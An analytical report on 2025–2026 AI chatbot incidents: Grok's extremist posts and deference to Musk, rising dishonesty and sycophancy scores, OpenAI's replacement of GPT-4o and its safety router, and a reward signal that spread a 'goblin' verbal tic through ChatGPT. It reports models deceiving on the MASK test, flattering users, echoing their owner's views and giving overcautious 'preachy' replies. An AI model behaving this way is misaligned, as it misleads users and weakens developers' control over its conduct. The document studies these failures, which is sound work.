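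The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the private version of Grok did not behave this way. Mowshowitz reported this at the time, and xAI said that none of its other services had been affected. If the public and private versions ran on the same model, the difference must come from instructions and live posts. Training could still have made the model easy to push toward this behavior. The two explanations are compatible, and most likely several changes combined to cause it.

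The published line and the old instructions were both in force when the worst posts appeared, and xAI removed both on the same day, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. xAI could measure this by running the same threads through four versions of Grok (with neither, with only the published line, with only the old instructions, and with both). It could then publish the share of extremist replies from each version. Its published ablation covers only lines from the old instructions.

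#### The New York Times test

No outsider appears to have reproduced the posts of July 8. The nearest attempt was a New York Times test, published in September 2025, of how xAI's prompt changes had affected Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API. They recreated older behavior by including the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

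By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So xAI could shift Grok's politics with a few sentences but could not control which answers moved or in which direction.

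The effect is clearest in Grok's responses to the question that had annoyed Musk in June, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say. With the July 6 fix, it answered that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents", which was wrong by NPR's account of the evidence.

The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that comes without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, which is good evidence that the published instructions caused the political slant. But the test used survey questions, which are very different from a hostile thread on X, so it provides little evidence about whether the instructions also led Grok to praise Hitler.

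### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the worst posts. It did so without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, called this "reckless" and wondered what tests the company had run, according to Fortune (2025). Users found two faults within days, both of which arose from searches.

Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. The most prominent recent material about Grok concerned the previous model's "MechaHitler" failure on July 8, and Grok 4 sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname.

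The other fault appeared when users asked for Grok's own opinion. When AFP asked whether people should colonize Mars, Grok began its research by looking for Musk's latest posts on the subject. Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher, asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, and it again reviewed Musk's posts first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

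The system prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk. Simon Willison proposed that the model had information that xAI made it and that Musk owns xAI, and so used his views as a guide to its own. xAI essentially confirmed this on July 15, saying that Grok, having no opinions as an AI, had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company".

xAI corrected both faults by editing the prompt, and Willison (2025) quotes the new lines. Grok's responses now had to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". For questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, it should treat outside sources as untrustworthy and avoid searching. xAI later extended that rule to cases where the user explicitly asks for a search.

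These fixes are narrow, and the rule on identity, read literally, forbids Grok from searching the web when a user asks what it posted on July 8. Grok needs that search because its training data may not include the event. xAI published no test of whether the rule blocked such searches in practice.

Reports disagree about what xAI did that day with Grok's permission to be "politically incorrect". BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says that xAI removed it, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes it as still present. The Decoder, summarizing the Times, says that xAI restored an earlier prompt containing it on July 15. xAI keeps several prompt files for different versions of Grok, so the reports may describe different files. In at least one file, xAI seems to have restored the wording within a week of deleting it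 during the crisis.

### What publishing the prompts achieved

Of all the remedies xAI tried in 2025, publishing the system prompts would be the easiest for other companies to copy. Because the prompts were public, journalists could report the July instructions before or during the worst posts, the Times could rerun old versions, and Willison could check xAI's description of a fix against the text. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, also used Grok 4's prompt as the neutral baseline for one of its experiments.

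Publishing Grok's system prompt did not prevent the July failure. Anyone could read the "politically incorrect" line, but even an expert would have had to run the prompt to learn its effects. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

The published files also did not show everything that Grok received. xAI said its code was adding instructions that the company had not noticed. Separately, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed prompts for characters that users could talk to, including one instructed to convince people that a secret global group controls the world. A more useful disclosure would be the complete text that reached the model for a given reply, with private information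 removed. On July 8, that would have revealed the old instructions within minutes.

### Grok 4.1 and the praise of Musk

On November 17, 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1, a general update meant to make conversation "more natural" and "fluid". This time a report on safety tests accompanied the release, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that the new model did worse than Grok 4 on both of the behavioral faults it measured. xAI tested two configurations, one that reasons before answering and one that responds directly:

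| Share of answers (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophantic | 7% | 19% | 23% |

The dishonesty test, MASK, has 1,000 questions. It puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, checks separately what the model believes, and counts how often the model's answer in that situation contradicts its belief. If xAI used every question once, the three-point rise for the direct version could be chance, but the six-point rise probably isn't.

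Sycophancy increased far more. In the sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4.1 accepted the wrong answer about three times as often as Grok 4.

The card nevertheless states that training the model against dishonesty and sycophancy reduced both. That can be true if xAI compared Grok 4.1 with a version that lacked the extra training. But users were moving from Grok 4, which had done better on these measures.

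The cause of the decline is unknown. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* connects it to the model's greater warmth, since Grok 4.1 also took the top places on a test of emotional intelligence. That is plausible but unproven, because xAI did not publish results for a warm version without the sycophancy. Unlike OpenAI in April, which had no sycophancy test in its launch process, xAI ran one, got a bad result and released the model anyway.

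Within days of the release, X users were collecting replies in which Grok praised Musk, ranking him above elite athletes for fitness and among the greatest minds in history. Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. Some users did write questions to provoke such answers, but a model that treated Musk like anyone else would have been less likely to give them.

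The higher sycophancy score is weak evidence for the cause of the November replies, because the test measured agreement with a user's mistakes rather than praise for the company's owner. The replies more closely resemble the July fault. xAI told Grok in July not to take its opinions from Musk, but that instruction does not cover a request to compare him with a basketball player. xAI published no ablation for the November replies, so attributing them to either the new model or an instruction remains a guess. Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk's Brain* reports an uglier example of the favoritism, Grok's answer to the hypothetical choice described in the title.

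xAI continued to train its models against deception and sycophancy in 2026. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, a language model judges how severe an undesirable behavior is, and the training process lowers the reward for responses that show it.

Grok's political answers continued to change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations, in which simulated users revealed their political identity. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its answers, both when first asked and when first pressed. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often, and the content of its answers also differed considerably. In the main part of the study, Grok was the only system whose answers about guns mirrored the views on abortion that a user had revealed. The study could not determine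 whether xAI intended the change between releases or caused it accidentally while training for something else.

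## The less flattering GPT-5 and its users' reaction, August 2025 to early 2026

On August 7, 2025, three months before xAI released a more sycophantic Grok, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn an April update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic, as OpenAI intended, but many users wanted GPT-4o back.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

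OpenAI also looked for some side effects and found, for example, that the fast model was significantly worse than GPT-4o at withholding threatening hate speech. But it was still developing its tests for emotional dependence, which it said was hard to measure partly because cases seemed to be rare. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that it had reduced flattery, but little about how many people depended on the manner it was changing.

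### A launch without warning

OpenAI gave users no transition period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and its existing GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025).

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users who objected to getting cheaper, less capable models from users who felt a personal loss. In the second group, the writer of a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) reports that some users had treated their favorite models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable, while others called it "mechanical" and "rigid".

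GPT-5 also made a bad first impression for a reason unrelated to its personality. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Sam Altman admitted that the router, which chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model, broke for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The early complaints were therefore about weaker answers and the loss of model choice as well as the cooler tone.

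Within a day or so, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was back for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

This meant OpenAI was again offering GPT-4o, which it considered less safe than GPT-5. OpenAI claims in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Altman had written on August 10 that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to reinforce the beliefs of users prone to delusion, according to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*.

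### Grief on Reddit after two updates

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared users' reaction to GPT-5 with the reaction to an earlier update of Replika, an AI companion app. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes their paper, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The removal also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. Like Google's block on the word "gorilla", it was an easy fix that took a feature away from many people who were not part of the problem. Italy still fined Replika's parent company, Luka, €5 million in 2025, and the app remains banned there.

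The researchers collected 54,861 posts made in Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT during the 30 days before and the 30 days after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative and identified its main emotion. They also recorded whether the post expressed a loss or mentioned mental health.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts about losing an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

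Replika's larger increase makes sense because people use it for intimacy, whereas most people probably don't go to ChatGPT for a companion. But the percentages are shares of posts, so they don't measure how many users were upset. A few people who post often, or people who post only when they are angry, could affect the percentages a lot.

The people who post on these forums are also unusual, because they choose to write about a chatbot in public and many are probably heavy users. De Freitas expected them to react more strongly than the average person. The mental health figures are word counts, and someone can write "depressed" without having depression.

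The study's before-and-after design also makes it hard to isolate the cause. The rise in negativity on the ChatGPT forum includes complaints about the broken router and anything else that annoyed users that month. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying users within a week, which may have shortened the reaction. The posts about a chatbot being "gone" are better evidence of attachment than the overall rise, because the broken router explains them much less well.

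### Whether a company can add warmth without cost

In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures. Futurism pointed out that the company had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a user complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses.

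The announcement implied that OpenAI could adjust GPT-5's tone without changing its judgment. University of Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that idea in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained GPT-4o and four openly available models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b) to sound warmer and checked whether the models made more mistakes.

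The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 responses. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, and told it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten responses for two passes.

The researchers tested the models before and after the warmth training on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). They used 500 questions from each dataset except Disinfo, which has only 125. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

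The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, and others suggested a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
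| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is misleading as a summary because the average for plain questions was 7.4. That is still a large effect, since errors rose by an average of 60% across the tasks relative to the original rate.

Because any fine-tuning might damage a model, the researchers also trained three of the models, as a control, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm models also wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to only 7.0.

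The control makes it likely that something about the warm responses caused the errors, though perhaps not warmth alone. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages by hand, and GPT-4o may have softened some corrections despite its instructions. If so, the models learned partly from responses that the rewriting had made less accurate. A company that used a language model to write its own warm training examples could easily make the same mistake.

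Standard tests would mostly have missed the problem, so a developer who relied on them could conclude that the change affected only style. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

These experiments don't establish that OpenAI's August change made GPT-5 less accurate. OpenAI may have used training that rewarded accuracy along with warmth, or it may only have edited the system prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt, the losses in accuracy were usually smaller and less consistent. But the results do show that a convincing test would have included messages from sad users who were wrong about something, and OpenAI did not say whether its internal tests included any.

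Cheng and colleagues found that tone mattered little, but their study varied tone separately from the advice. A company that trains a model to be warm may change both, so the experiments also limit what can be concluded from that finding.

### Moving sensitive messages to another model

GPT-5's cool manner did not make it safe for lonely or distressed people. Researchers at Hugging Face, an AI company, tested it on more than 350 prompts and found that it set fewer boundaries than o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. When users shared vulnerabilities, it recommended talking to a human half as often as o3 did, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, because the researchers compared GPT-5 with o3.

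In September, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that could temporarily pass messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first described such routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", which would cover far fewer conversations.

The router was partly a consequence of restoring GPT-4o, a popular model that handled emotional conversations less well. OpenAI now sent some of those conversations to another model, so users who had fought to get GPT-4o back lost its replies to some of the messages for which they probably valued it most.

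Subscribers objected both to the switching and to its secrecy, since ChatGPT identified the active model only when a user asked. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater", meaning it was only for show. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system chose a model for each message and that the switch was temporary.

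Both sides had a reasonable point. A person in crisis may not choose the safest model, so a purely voluntary safeguard would miss some of the people who most need it. But an adult who pays for a particular model can reasonably expect to be told when another one answers. A visible label would have done this without weakening the safeguard much. The safeguard also risked switching people to a stricter model unnecessarily, since a message can be emotional without indicating danger, as when someone is writing a sad scene for a novel.

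### The October update on distress

On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to better recognize distress and encourage people to seek help from others. It also began sending sensitive parts of conversations to that model to get users help faster, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025).

More than 170 mental health clinicians helped with the work, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior in sensitive conversations, then used them to train and test the model. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user but says it is there to add to the good things people provide, not replace them.

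OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A response counted as unsatisfactory if it did not fully follow OpenAI's guides. The company measured the change in three ways:

| Subject | Unsatisfactory responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Satisfactory responses in difficult tests, August to October | Undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
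|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | −65% | 27% to 92% | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | 77% to 91% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | −80% | 50% to 97% | −42% |

The middle column makes the August model look worse than it was in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed.

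The clinicians' ratings are the most independent evidence, and they show the smallest improvement. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than GPT-5, so one would expect a larger improvement. The difference may arise because they rated different conversations, but automated graders that apply OpenAI's guides may also score a model trained on those guides too highly. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

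Every comparison with GPT-5 used the August 15 version. OpenAI announced the warmer tone around then, so that version probably already included it. The figures therefore can't show whether the warmer tone made GPT-5 worse with distressed users. To find out, OpenAI would have had to run the same tests on the model it launched on August 7.

OpenAI tested the October model on other subjects too, and most scores improved. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows small declines on extremist content, from 0.933 to 0.925, and on short factual questions. Correct answers to those questions fell from 46% to 44%, and invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. With about 4,000 questions, the fall in correct answers could be chance, but the rise in invented ones probably isn't. That rise is small compared with the improvement for people in crisis.

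The safety tests measured whether responses broke OpenAI's rules, so they could not detect a model that treated ordinary sadness as an emergency. In January 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it still needed to address "overly cautious or preachy responses". It did not attribute them to the October update, and several other changes could have caused them.

OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. In the spring of 2025, 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been about 750,000 people.

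### GPT-4o's final retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days' notice was much better than none, but it was not "plenty" for someone who regarded the model as a friend. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access through the API.

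OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities and that users could adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among those who could.

OpenAI kept adjusting the default tone in the meantime. It called *GPT‑5.1* (2025), released in November, "warmer". On January 22, 2026, it edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational. On February 10, three days before GPT-4o disappeared, OpenAI said it had made GPT-5.2 Instant's tone "more measured and grounded". These changes don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest the company had not found one manner that suited everyone.

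### Whether the distress counts against the fix

Some users thought OpenAI was wrong to replace GPT-4o at all. Their best evidence is their own testimony that the model helped them. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that people described losing the model much as they would the death of a friend. De Freitas also said that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

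This testimony deserves some weight, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that people are not always good judges of whether a flattering adviser helps them. A user can sincerely credit GPT-4o with getting them through a bad year and still have received some harmful advice from it.

A second view is that the fix was right but OpenAI introduced it badly. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* blamed much of the trouble on a botched launch that left users with lower limits and "stupider models". Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. The record of the launch strongly supports this view. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o available for a few months, announced an end date and offered a warmer setting from the start. That would have prevented much of the anger, though probably not the grief of people who felt a companion had become someone else.

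Others saw the distress as confirmation of the harm that OpenAI was trying to end. The thread on Newgas's page includes a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, on the theory that OpenAI had made its product less addictive and its customers had demanded the old one back. The comparison fits the commercial pressure on OpenAI well, but it fits the users less well. Their distress shows that they were attached to GPT-4o, but not whether the attachment was harming them, because people also grieve when they lose things that were good for them.

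The second view has the best support. OpenAI had good reason to reduce flattery, and no evidence about users' grief suggests it should have left GPT-4o unchanged. But it replaced the whole model, so users lost GPT-4o's warmth, habits and creative style along with its flattery, and it is unclear from the protest which of these they missed.

A better study would follow the same people for several months after the change. If their distress faded and they spent more time with friends, that would support the view that GPT-4o had been harming them. If they remained lonelier than before, the users who defended GPT-4o would have a much stronger case. Researchers could also repeat the Reddit analysis for February 2026, when OpenAI gave notice and the launch problems were long over, to see how much of the August reaction came from how OpenAI made the change.

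## A rewarded personality that spread goblins through ChatGPT, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a cooler default manner and four optional personalities. One of them, Nerd (later renamed Nerdy), helped give ChatGPT a habit of calling things goblins. The habit was mostly comic, but OpenAI traced its cause more fully than companies did in most of the other cases.

### What the personalities were for

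After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised that users would be able to "choose from multiple default personalities". The personalities released on August 7 match that promise, but OpenAI did not present them as fulfilling it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) covers the April update in a section on sycophancy and lists two remedies, new tests and better training. It introduces the Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd personalities separately and attributes them to improvements in "steerability", or how well the model follows instructions about its behavior. It connects them to sycophancy only in a sentence stating that all four met or exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for reducing it.

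When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on November 12, it said it offered a choice of personalities because users' tastes differ. It added three personalities and renamed Nerd without otherwise changing it. *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay about the launch by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gives the same reason. But Simo worried that personalization could go too far if ChatGPT only told users what they wanted to hear. She compared this to editing her husband so that he always agreed with her.

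The April promise may well have led to the personalities, but OpenAI did not call Nerdy a fix for flattery. Nerdy was a new feature that OpenAI had checked for sycophancy, the fault that embarrassed it in April, and a sycophancy test would not normally count mentions of goblins.

### From complaints to a reward signal

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, the first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

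These are relative figures, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A rare word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare, which may be why the company wasn't alarmed.

The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

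This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. Users who had selected Nerdy received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". These shares imply that the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. An internet trend would have affected the personalities more evenly.

Nerdy's system prompt was an obvious possible cause, because it told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and mentioning a comic creature is an easy way to do that. But OpenAI considered the prompt only a partial explanation, because mentions of creatures seemed to rise from one model to the next. It suspected that something in how it trained models to adopt personalities was strengthening the habit.

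To check, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the reward had been unrelated to those words, the figure would have been about half. OpenAI did not say how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it examined, though there must have been at least 21, since no smaller number produces that percentage.

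OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it explained why Nerdy answers contained so many goblins but not why other answers did. The company then tracked how often models used the words during training, with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

This is good evidence that the Nerdy reward spread the habit, but it does not show where the habit began. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed ChatGPT's fondness for such creatures for at least a year, since around April 2025, which was months before OpenAI launched the Nerd personality. OpenAI conceded that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. The reward may therefore have amplified a small existing habit.

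OpenAI also did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 warmer than its predecessor, and early testers found it surprisingly playful, so part of the November increase may have come from its new default tone.

### How a reward for one personality changed the others

The Nerdy instructions are extra text in the model's input, and the model uses the same weights with or without them. When reinforcement learning makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy instructions, it adjusts these shared weights, and nothing in the method confines the change to conversations that include the instructions.

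A proportional rise is easy to overlook in product statistics. In an invented example that matches OpenAI's shares, ChatGPT gives 1,000,000 responses. The 25,000 Nerdy ones contain 100 goblins, and the other 975,000 contain 50. Further training then triples both rates:

| | Goblins in Nerdy responses | Goblins in other responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 100 | 50 | 150 |
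| After the training | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| After the company also retires Nerdy | 0 | 154 | 154 |

Nerdy accounts for two thirds of the goblin mentions both before and after the training, so that share alone doesn't show that the problem has spread beyond Nerdy. Retiring the personality removes about two thirds of the mentions, but still leaves slightly more than there were at the start, when Nerdy was available.

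OpenAI also described a slower route, by which the habit could pass from one round of training to the next:

1. The reward gives playful answers higher scores.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. The company uses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
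5. The model then produces the tic even more readily.

A model that only imitates examples should use a word about as often as the examples do, so the growth has to come from the reward or from selecting high-scoring answers. Suppose the reward doubles the share of answers that mention goblins in each generation of models, and the next generation starts by imitating the result. The share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2, then 4, then 8. If the company then removes the reward, the doubling stops, but the next model still learns from examples in which 8 of every 1,000 answers mention goblins.

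The loop can also spread a habit beyond its original setting. If a company reuses a Nerdy answer as a training example but leaves out the Nerdy instructions, the new model learns to talk that way to everyone. OpenAI did not say whether it had done this, but it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found related tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

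The parallel rise during training shows the direct effect fairly clearly. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because OpenAI reported only that the suspicious examples existed and did not give their number or measure how much they contributed.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favored goblins, and it filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These remedies suit the cause well because they address both the reward and the examples it left in the training data.

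Mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell quickly after OpenAI retired the personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Users could never select the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This is the most convincing evidence that the habit was in the model's weights and didn't depend on the user's settings.

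OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added a rule to Codex's system prompt instead of retraining the model. The rule forbade the model to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

#### The ban becomes the story

OpenAI publishes the code for the command-line version of Codex, including its instructions, so anyone could read the ban. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that it appeared twice. Wired reported the ban on April 28, within about a week of the model's release.

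The rule looked bizarre without an explanation. Gizmodo rejected the idea that the creatures were secret marker words for detecting attacks on the system. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied it. Sam Altman joked about training GPT-6 with "extra goblins". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI published its explanation on the Wednesday because so many people were talking about the subject.

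The attention produced some evidence from outside the company. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted what appeared to be a search of messages from his own GPT-5.5 assistants. At least one had used "goblin" several times in a day. Pash replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban. Gizmodo's reporter thought the model seemed to use the word much as a person uses "thingy". LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, also found that GPT-5.5 used such words more, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*. LMArena ran the model without OpenAI's ban, which covered only Codex.

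The ban was a narrow fix, but it covered far more than the fault. OpenAI's search had found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, yet the rule applies to frogs and every other animal. It exempts creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, which should cover a programmer writing a game about goblins. The exemption might not cover a useful comparison, such as explaining a search method in terms of foraging ants. OpenAI published no test of what the rule suppressed.

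OpenAI published a command that deletes the lines containing "goblins" from GPT-5.5's instructions and starts Codex with the rest. It offered this as a joke for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free", but outsiders could also use it to test the effect of those lines by comparing Codex's behavior with and without them.

ChatGPT's goblin habit had a very different cause from Grok's unprompted replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, though Mother Jones saw a resemblance and argued that companies concerned about safety should not have chatbots that are so easy to manipulate. xAI could end Grok's behavior by restoring the earlier prompt, but nobody had instructed ChatGPT to mention goblins, and the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 after OpenAI withdrew the personality that encouraged it.

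### Experiments on behavior that spreads

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment, prompted by OpenAI's account, that tested how far a trained habit spreads. The researchers had a language model answer many kinds of user requests and include the word "Goblin" in every answer. They then trained copies of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the answers. Each copy was trained with a different prefix, a fixed piece of text that comes before the user's request, much like a system prompt. The researchers then counted how often each copy mentioned goblins under its own prefix and under others.

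The habit spread much further with some training prefixes than with others. To explain the difference, the researchers compared persona vectors, which summarize how the model's internal activity changes when it adopts a particular character. The further a prefix moved the model from its default persona, the less the habit tended to spread beyond that prefix.

This suggests that Nerdy might have leaked because an enthusiastic mentor who explains things is fairly close to ChatGPT's ordinary manner, unlike a pirate. Only OpenAI could check this, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. The experiment also made the habit much stronger than Nerdy did, by putting a goblin in every example, and it used imitation, whereas OpenAI's trouble began with a reward. It is therefore a better test of the later steps in OpenAI's loop than of the first.

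#### Emergent misalignment

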